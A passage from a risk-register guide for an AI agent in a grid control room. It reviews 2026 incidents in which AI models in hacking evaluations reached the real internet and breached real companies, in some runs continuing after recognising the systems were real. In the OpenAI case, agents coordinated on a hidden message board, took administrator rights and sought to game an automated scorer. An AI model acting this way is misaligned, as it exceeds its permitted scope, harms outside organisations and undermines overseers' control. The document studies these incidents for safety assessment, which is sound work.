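An assessment that starts from the safeguards can miss interactions that don't disable a safeguard. The planning study from last March would not appear in the table, because the agent caused that problem by looking for a replacement for missing data. Assessors can find such cases by asking, or preferably testing, what the agent does when each of its data sources is missing.

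When the people compiling the register meet each department to discuss its controls, they should also ask whether the agent has made any shared hazard more common. The IT administrators would probably mention the large number of access requests right away.

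## Incidents in which ordinary faults and AI behaviour combined

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several accidents in which an ordinary fault combined with an AI agent's behaviour. Most happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack, so the appropriate comparison is the same test with a conventional security scanner instead of the agent. We can only judge with hindsight whether a risk register would have revealed how each accident could happen.

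### An internet connection that nobody knew about

Companies often test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. The model has to break into a fictional target, such as an invented company, and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Irregular, an Israeli company, runs these exercises for several AI developers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. This fault closely resembles the misconfigured permissions in the control room, since in both cases someone believed a setting was off when it was on.

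In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

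In another exercise, an unreleased research model also failed to reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Neither the internet connection nor the models' behaviour would have caused the break-ins alone. In a closed network, the models would have kept searching and probably failed the exercise. A conventional scanner aimed at the invented company's name might also have reached the real company, but would more likely have listed its weaknesses than taken its data. The break-ins also depended on weak passwords and unprotected pages at the affected companies, which Anthropic did not control.

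A register limited to AI-specific hazards could easily have included "the model attacks a system outside the exercise", with the closed network as the control. The assessors might then have scored the risk as low without anyone having checked that the network was closed. A row for misconfigured network access would have given someone a reason to test the connection. Anthropic lists that check and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

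The control-room operator could make the same mistake when it replays old faults to test its agent. Suppose an administrator copies the switching software but forgets to disconnect the copy from the real switches. The agent drafts a switching sequence for a storm from two winters ago, an engineer approves it in the belief that it is only a test, and the software opens a real breaker.

### A malicious package on 15 real systems

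During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 used the same open connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

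Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then reasoned that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could open the accounts it needed. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise, and says the model's behaviour fell short of what the company wants.

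Anthropic believes that in this accident the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The company would need to list that weakness in its own register whether or not AI agents existed, because the weakness alone could let in malware from any criminal. Anthropic's testers could hardly have listed it in theirs, because they had no dealings with the company, but they could have listed the open connection.

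PyPI's security systems, an ordinary safeguard, also limited the damage by automatically removing the package. The removal did not depend on identifying the package as written by an AI model.

### One fault at four companies

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during Irregular's exercises in May 2026. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, in one run the fictional target again had the same name as a real company, and the model got into that company by guessing a password. In two other runs, it found login details for other companies in public repositories and used them.

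Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after identifying the services as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model retrieved no information. The harm was therefore unauthorised access, which is serious, but less serious than Opus 4.7's theft of data.

Both models had an open connection and an invented target that shared a real company's name, so the difference in harm was probably due partly to how the models behaved. But the comparison is limited because Google has not named the model and the targets had different defences. Anthropic similarly warns about comparing its own three models, since the incidents were not designed as an experiment.

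Without the open connection, Gemini could not have reached any of these companies. As in the Anthropic cases, a register that left out network faults would have missed this route.

Meta also disclosed that one of its models had got into an outside organisation during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributes the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. OpenAI's breach in Irregular's tests was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

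Although four companies announced breaches, an incident count should include only one ordinary fault, because their shared supplier left internet access on.

### An outage at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face followed two months of smaller problems at OpenAI. The agents involved had no direct internet access, but they could get software through an internal package server. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

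| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that needs a missing file leaves a request for it on the package server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy traffic makes the server unavailable |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds the break-in, rebuilds the server and removes a credential that the agents shared |
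| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw in the server |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

The outage on 4 July was a separate accident, in which the AI behaviour caused the ordinary fault. The agents sent enough traffic to stop the server, although they had got that far partly because its software had a flaw and nobody stopped the test after an alarm. The harm was small because the server was internal and OpenAI's customers did not depend on it.

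The outage also exposed the break-in. Staff investigating it found an unauthorised administrator account that the agents had created more than a week earlier.

If an AI team left server outages to the IT department, its risk register would not show that an outage could be a sign of agents misbehaving. OpenAI's staff treated this outage as a security incident, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on.

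Something similar could happen in the control room. If the agent overloads the records system with requests, the IT department might simply buy more capacity, and the AI assessors would never learn that the agent had been searching every maintenance note since 1998.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that people had accidentally made public. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

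Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with Greenblatt contributing from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a new message board on the package server and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep all these agents isolated from one another.

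Besides the leaked credentials, another ordinary fault was a test with some impossible tasks. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. In some tasks, the specified flaw cannot be used in the intended way. Any large set of software tests is likely to contain a few broken ones, and a conventional program would report a failure and move on.

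OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

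The investigators disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The company's timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the agents suspected it hosted the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in an unintended way, but OpenAI had not included that check.

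Moving the solutions somewhere safer would help if the agents were looking for solutions, but would do little if they were looking for information on the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would give them less reason to look for either.

A human criminal could have used the leaked credentials without any AI, though perhaps not to do as much damage in three days. The agents may not have needed the credentials, since they had already found several previously unknown flaws and might have found another way in.

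A register limited to AI-specific hazards might have included agents leaving their test environment, but it would probably have missed the broken tasks, the leaked credentials and the chance that staff would let a test continue after an alarm. Nobody yet knew about the particular flaws in the package server, so no register could have listed them. A register could still have included "an unknown flaw in the server that every agent uses", which would prompt the assessors to ask what else would contain the agents. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective.

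The attack may also have ended partly because of an unrelated interruption. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. If it was an ordinary technical fault, it made the accident less severe.

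### Faults that made no difference

Removing the shared credential, an apparently obvious cause of the attack, did not keep OpenAI's agents off the internet. The agents had used the credential in May to leave messages for one another, and in June to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed it from new work on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. Their new message board needed only the basic permissions for installing software.

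Even if an assessor had listed the shared credential, named an owner and made sure the owner removed it, the attack would still have been possible. Recording a shared hazard in the register and dealing with it does not guarantee that the accident will be prevented.

The credential made no difference to the agents' access in July, but it could already have affected their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the agents that created the new message board had trained while the old one existed, and they may have learned the habit of using one then.

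An unpatched computer inside OpenAI's own systems is a clearer example. Agents used a publicly known flaw to take control of it on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, so this fault could not have contributed to the break-in. OpenAI still had good reason to fix the machine. A list of every weakness found after an accident will include some that had nothing to do with it.

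### Operational failure or AI failure?

The companies classify these combinations differently. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because its models had been told they had no internet access. Google did not regard its incidents as misalignment either, because Gemini stopped. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned but includes the impossible tasks among the causes.

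Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. A capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack something, and designers often make the targets realistic, so a real company's website would not clearly look out of place. But the explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the breaches to an AI system malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, although its summary is AI-generated.

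These labels can determine which team records the risk. If a company calls the Opus 4.7 breach operational, the IT department may write a row about network settings and leave out the model's decision to continue, while the AI team may leave out the internet connection if the breach is called an alignment failure. A short causal account would avoid this: "A test machine has internet access that nobody knows about, the agent mistakes a real company for its target, and it takes the company's data." The two teams can then agree on who owns which control.

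### What the evidence can support

Companies did much of the investigation into their own accidents. Anthropic searched its own records and, when it published its findings, was discussing an outside review with METR. OpenAI wrote its own technical report, and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a narrower scope.

Wijk and colleagues disclose that they spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything non-public. They could not assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important without an explicit note in the text.

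The investigators had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol made errors in its analysis, and in one case it failed to state clearly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

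METR acknowledges that a full investigation into root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants outside investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

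The evidence excludes accidents that nobody discloses. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. Google did not think its incidents needed public disclosure and confirmed them after a newspaper investigated. According to Engadget, OpenAI has also revealed that its agents hacked RubyGems, a community-run software service, in May.

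The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These reports are not necessarily made public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

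The incidents also happened in an unusual setting, because the companies were deliberately testing hacking skills and had switched off some of the safeguards that customers get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they used the software and instructions from its public products. This is the company's estimate for its own products, but it is a good reason not to apply the test results directly to a control room. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also cautioned, in *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, that the first two disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry.

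Nobody has counted the ordinary faults that led to no harm. The closest available count is from Anthropic, which found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate may understate the chance that an open connection leads to a break-in, because the total covers runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many models may never have looked for a connection. If only 600 runs had involved a model that found a working connection, the chance would be one in 100.

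The operator can use these incidents as evidence that such accidents are possible and as a source of questions for a what-if session. To estimate how likely such accidents are in its own control room, it should record every network fault and what the agent did during it, including faults that led to no accident. If the agent acted outside its scope in two of 40 faults, the rate would be 5 per cent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 17 per cent.

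## What readers of a register overlook and how exclusions are recorded

Assessors who leave a hazard out of a register usually know why. A manager who opens the register a year later sees only the hazards it lists and has to work out what is missing. In the 1970s, three psychologists tested how well people do this, using a diagram of reasons a car might not start.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and sorts its possible causes into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people several versions of a tree for a car that fails to start and compared their judgements. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the effect of removing whole branches.

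The full tree had six named branches, with specific causes such as loose battery terminals listed under them, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". College students imagined 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

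In the table, a dash marks a branch that the researchers removed.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Short tree 1 (29 students) | Short tree 2 (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
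| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the missing branches | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, the ignition and mischief for 39 delays in 100. In the first short tree, which left out those branches, "all other problems" should have grown by 39 but grew by only about 6. Students attributed most of the missing delays to the battery, the fuel and the engine instead. With the second short tree, they moved about 28 per cent of the missing delays to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for the first.

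In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also asked how likely a starting failure was, whatever the cause. People who had seen a short tree thought a failure was less likely than people who had seen the full one.

The researchers then repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put "all other problems" at 6.0. The 16 who saw the first short tree put it at 21.5, when it should have reached 44.1. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing delays to the right place and the students only 16 per cent, though with so few mechanics some of the difference could be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that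 people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little, but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this mistake. The first is availability, because people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch brings nothing to mind. The second is ambiguity, because people may be unsure where a cause belongs and count a bad ignition as an engine problem. The third is credibility, because people may trust whoever drew the tree and assume that anything important would be on it.

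All three explanations could apply to a manager who reads the control room's register. The manager might not think of the router, might assume that the row for wrong advice already covers wrong advice during a network outage, or might trust the assessors to have listed everything serious. Recording the excluded hazard in the register, along with who deals with it, should help in each case, so the operator doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

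### Would a manager make the same mistake?

Scope statements often end with a sentence such as "other hazards are covered elsewhere". This serves roughly the same purpose as "All Other Problems" did in the experiment, where the students also received a warning. A general disclaimer is therefore unlikely to help readers much.

The second study is more worrying for an operator. If the control room's register lists only the four AI-specific hazards, a manager may overestimate their importance and underestimate how often an unsafe switching command will get through from any cause. The manager might then decide that the monitor doesn't need backup power.

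There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. The "correct" figures in the experiment came from other students, not repair records, and the students were a poor standard: mechanics attributed 41 delays in 100 to the battery, while the students attributed 26. The full tree may also have led people to give too much weight to minor branches, which would make the error with the short trees look larger than it was.

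The missing branches accounted for 39% and 53% of delays, and leaving out a hazard that causes 1% of accidents would mislead people much less. The students also worked from a single page. A manager can phone the IT department and probably knows that other registers exist, but has little reason to call with only ten minutes before a budget meeting.

Readers of a register probably underestimate what is missing, but an operator can't learn from the experiment by how much. The operator could run its own version in an afternoon by giving half of its engineers the complete list of hazards and the other half a list without the shared ones, then asking both groups to estimate how many of the next 100 unsafe commands would come from each cause. With only a dozen engineers in each group, the result would be rough, but it would concern the operator's own hazards.

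Readers who try to fill the gaps from memory may also think of the wrong hazards. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Participants overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones. They thought murder was about as common as death from a stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. An agent obeying an intruder's planted instruction is more dramatic than a router failure, so the router failure is probably the hazard that readers need to see in writing.

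### Too many rows

Readers may forget hazards that a register leaves out, but listing every hazard can hide the serious ones among the trivial. A manager with an hour to review the register has six minutes per row if it has ten rows, but only one minute per row if it has 60. In the longer register, a row about the agent obeying hidden instructions, listed 48th, may get no more attention than the row about the car park.

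The fault-tree experiment gives this argument some support. Students blamed the battery for 43 of every 100 delays when three branches were missing, and for 26 when all six were included. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the estimates had to add up to 100. But a manager who divides a fixed safety budget has the same problem, since each extra row in the register can take money from the others.

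Listing a hazard can also make it seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an improbable hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so raises the perceived risk regardless of the evidence. In their example, leading genetic researchers drew public attention to the remote chance of contamination from newly created organisms. The public debate became heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and the researchers soon regretted raising the issue.

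The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* advises teams to identify as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely they seem. This is good advice for a first meeting, but a manager shouldn't have to read about every scenario in equal detail. The operator can record an excluded hazard and the reason for excluding it, without analysing it further. US nuclear sites already have to give the basis for every exclusion. If the assessors have talked to the department that controls the hazard, the record should take them about ten minutes to write, while a full analysis might take days.

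If the records of excluded hazards are in an appendix that nobody opens, readers will overlook those hazards again. A sensible compromise is to put the analysed rows first on the main sheet, then give each excluded hazard one short line with a link to its full record, such as "Server-room fire: excluded, see record 2". This is much more specific than "other hazards", but the experiment doesn't prove that it is enough, because the full tree listed specific causes under each branch and not just a name.

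### What to write in an exclusion record

A useful exclusion record has seven fields: the hazard, the reason for excluding it, the rule or document that controls it, its owner, the assumption behind the exclusion, the conditions for returning the hazard to the register, and the review date.

The first field should briefly describe how the hazard causes harm, as in any other row. "Fire" is too broad, because the assessors may want to exclude a fire that stops every computer in the control room but keep one that stops only the monitor.

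When the assessors exclude a hazard, they should write that it is no larger with the agent than with the conventional software, and that they looked for a plausible link to an unsafe command and found none. It is not enough to write that any control room has the hazard. If they tested something, such as what happens to waiting sequences when the fire alarm sounds, they should give the date and the result.

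The reference to the controlling document needs a row number and a version. "See facilities register" makes the reader search for an entry that may not exist. "Facilities register, row 14, June version" takes a few seconds longer to write, but anyone with access to the file can check it. The entry should identify the owner by job title, since people leave, and the person who holds that job should have agreed to own the hazard.

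The assumption is probably the most useful field, because it gives later readers something to test. Slovic and colleagues list failing to foresee common-cause failures among the ways experts misjudge risk. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. A written assumption that the cables followed separate routes would have given an inspector a reason to check them.

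A condition for returning an excluded hazard to the register has to be something a particular person would notice. "If the agent's account gains control of any equipment in the server room" is a good condition because an administrator has to make that change. "If the agent becomes significantly more capable" is a poor one because nobody will know on which day it happened.

The review date is for changes that happen too slowly to trigger any condition. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees can encourage people to build on land that floods. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. No single new house would prompt a review of the levee. Over two or three years, the control room's engineers may likewise forget how to write switching sequences by hand, and a review every six months gives someone a chance to notice.

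The operator should also keep "excluded" separate from "accepted". In the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, acceptance is a choice about an identified risk that is within the organisation's tolerance. Somebody has to estimate a risk to know that it is within tolerance, and nobody has estimated an excluded hazard. In a spreadsheet both may appear as "no action", so a manager could easily mistake a hazard that nobody has analysed for one that assessors found to be small.

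The operator could make these changes without new software by adding the missing columns to its existing spreadsheet. The toolkit allows a team to use its existing risk register, provided that people can see and update the risks, the measures against them and their owners.

Information that applies to every row belongs in the scope statement at the top. Ziosi and colleagues include the system's intended application, operating conditions, boundaries, AI models and data in its scope and context. The operator should also record any assumptions that apply to the whole register and what has changed since the last version. For the control room, the scope statement would give the model version and the baseline for comparison, and list unintended uses, such as asking the agent to write the handover notes. The operator may have to press the vendor for some of these details. Ziosi and colleagues note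 that developers can describe a model's intended uses and limitations in documents often called model cards or system cards, but that adoption is uneven.

### Who may exclude a hazard?

An assessor who has spent three weeks on a register has good reason to want it finished, so someone else should probably approve its exclusions too.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses who should decide which hazards count in safety cases for frontier AI. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have used them for decades. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases use the name without following enough of the established practice. Most AI safety cases concentrate on catastrophic hazards and the moment of deployment, and it remains unclear which hazards a developer should identify.

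Goal misspecification occurs when developers give a system a goal that doesn't match what they want. One influential proposal for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes that cause "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification becomes a hazard only when its harm reaches that scale, and who would decide that it had.

Suppose the agent ranks network faults by the number of complaints instead of by medical need. Assessors should record this flaw as a hazard whether it affects one street or a whole region, because it is a potential source of harm at either scale. Its severity only determines what the operator should do about it. If the assessors apply a severity threshold before recording hazards, they will have no entry to reconsider when the operator buys a neighboring network and the agent's mistakes affect twice as many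 people.

In the older industries, a system's stakeholders, such as its regulators, users and developers, have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. A named risk owner then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. The control room could adapt this by having the assessor propose an exclusion and the hazard's owner agree to it. If the hazard could hurt a field crew, a crew supervisor should have to agree as well.

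A second opinion on an exclusion is useful because experts can be very confident and wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. The chance of that would have been 1 in 128 if the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors. But they may well have shared some mistaken ideas about clay, so the second reviewer should preferably come from another department.

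Signatures can also become routine. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also discuss a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence. The same objection applies to exclusion records, because an assessor who sets out to justify an exclusion will tend to notice the facts that support it.

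Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so it should change as the evidence does. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of many careful design decisions, not just because they passed a final test. Their argument is persuasive, but it rests on practice in other industries. Their worked example covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, and they present it as an illustration, not a test of whether their approach makes AI safer.

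As a simpler precaution, the control room can have one person spend ten minutes at each review arguing that an exclusion is wrong. If that person can name a plausible accident, the assessors analyse the hazard. Otherwise, they keep the exclusion and put a new date on its record.

### Five rows from the control room

The following two records cover an ordinary workplace accident and the server-room fire, both hazards that the fictional operator has excluded.

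| Field | Record 1: excluded outright | Record 2: excluded with re-entry conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A technician burns a hand on the backup generator's exhaust | A fire in the server room stops the control room's computers |
| Reason for exclusion | Just as likely with the conventional software; no plausible link to an unsafe command | Just as likely with the conventional software; the connector, monitor and approval screen all stop together, so no sequence gets through |
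| Controlling document | Workplace safety rules; facilities register, row 9 | Fire plan; facilities register, row 14 |
| Owner | Facilities manager | Facilities manager; the control-room manager watches for the re-entry conditions |
| Assumption relied on | The technicians' work does not depend on the agent | Waiting sequences lapse when the fire alarm sounds, and the agent controls nothing in the room |
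| Re-entry conditions | None beyond the regular review | The monitor or approval screen moves to another building; waiting sequences no longer lapse; the agent gains control of equipment in the room |
| Review date | Once a year | Every six months |

Record 1 lists the generator only because it is hot. A generator that fails to start is a different hazard, and the assessors still need a row for the monitor losing power while the agent keeps working.

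The other three rows cover hazards the operator has analysed, so they include estimates and treatments. The dollar figures are invented and come from the earlier examples.

| Field | Row 3: readmitted | Row 4: AI-specific | Row 5: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | An intruder with a stolen password uses the agent to plan damaging switching sequences | The vendor replaces the model overnight, and the same alarms lead to different sequences | A network fault leaves the monitor and the engineer without current data while the agent keeps drafting sequences |
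| Why it is in this register | The agent raises the expected loss from $200,000 to $1 million a year | The conventional software has no such hazard; the expected loss is $300,000 a year | The combination adds about $500,000 a year to what separate rows would show |
| Existing controls | The IT department's password rules | An engineer approves every sequence | An engineer approves every sequence, but may be looking at old measurements |
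| Planned treatment | An alarm designed for the agent's account, and limits on what the account can read | A week's notice from the vendor, and a replay of old faults before the new model goes live | A program that holds back all sequences when the monitor is silent or the measurements are old |
| Owner | IT security manager | Control-room manager | Control-room manager |
| Review date | Every three months | At every update | After every network fault |

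The operator originally excluded stolen passwords because the IT department already controlled that hazard. The exclusion relied on the alarm for unusually fast access to records, which an administrator later switched off for the agent's account. The assessors then had to analyse the hazard. They should leave the old exclusion in the file with the date and the reason for readmission. Otherwise a new assessor might exclude it again for the original reason.

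Row 5 needs an estimate of the risk that remains after treatment. If the program that holds back sequences fails in one in ten network faults, the interaction still adds about $50,000 a year. This is below the operator's threshold of $250,000, so the control-room manager can reasonably accept it. The row's status then changes to "accepted", with the estimate beside it.

A complete register for the control room would have more rows, for hazards such as hidden instructions, wrong advice, misconfigured permissions and an unavailable agent. It might have 15 analysed rows and 20 exclusions. A manager could read the analysed rows in an hour and skim the names of the exclusions in another two minutes.

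### When an excluded hazard comes back

Suppose that in June the operator wants to cut its electricity bill. The agent already reads temperature measurements, so the facilities team asks the IT department to let the agent adjust the building's cooling and ventilation. The request looks harmless to the administrator and unrelated to switching.

But the permission also covers the vents in the server room. The extinguishing system there floods the room with gas, which works only if the vents stay shut. In a fire, the agent might notice the heat and open the vents.

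One of the re-entry conditions in record 2 is that the agent gains control of equipment in the room, so the assessors now have to analyse the fire. They estimate that the room will have one fire every 200 years. A fire would do $1 million of damage if the gas worked and $20 million if it didn't, and they guess that the agent would open the vents half the time. The permission therefore adds an expected loss of:

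1/200 × 0.5 × $19 million = $47,500 a year

That is well below the threshold, so the operator could accept the risk. It could also leave the server-room vents out of the permission, which would have almost no downside and would keep the exclusion in place. When a re-entry condition is met, the assessors must analyse the hazard, but they may still conclude that it is small.

This only works if someone connects the request with the record. In the earlier example, administrators change the agent's permissions about ten times a week, and they won't read 20 exclusion records each time. The request form could instead ask whether the change lets the agent read or control something it couldn't before. If one request in 20 gets a "yes", the assessors would have to check the records about once every two weeks. They can search the records for the equipment's name, which is another reason to write specific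 assumptions.

A model update can bring back an excluded hazard even if nobody changes a permission. Many substations have a few switches with out-of-date labels. The operator had excluded this hazard because engineers look up each switch on the network diagram. Crews attach photographs to their notes, but the agent could read only text, which the assessors had recorded as an assumption. In September the vendor releases a model that can also read images. The agent now reads an old label in a photograph, treats it as current, and drafts a sequence for the wrong switch.

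The vendor would probably announce image reading as an improvement without mentioning switch labels. An assessor who filters the exclusion records for assumptions about the model could find the problem in a few minutes. The solution may be as simple as requiring the agent to take every switch number from the network diagram.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages government departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service. A shared log could also help with exclusions. If ten control rooms had all excluded a hazard on the assumption that the agent reads only text, the first to notice that this was no longer true could warn the other nine.

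Vendors don't always announce updates, so the operator should test the assumptions it can test easily. Once a month, an engineer could attach a photograph of a switch label to a practice note and ask the agent for the number on the label. If the agent gets it right, the exclusion is out of date.
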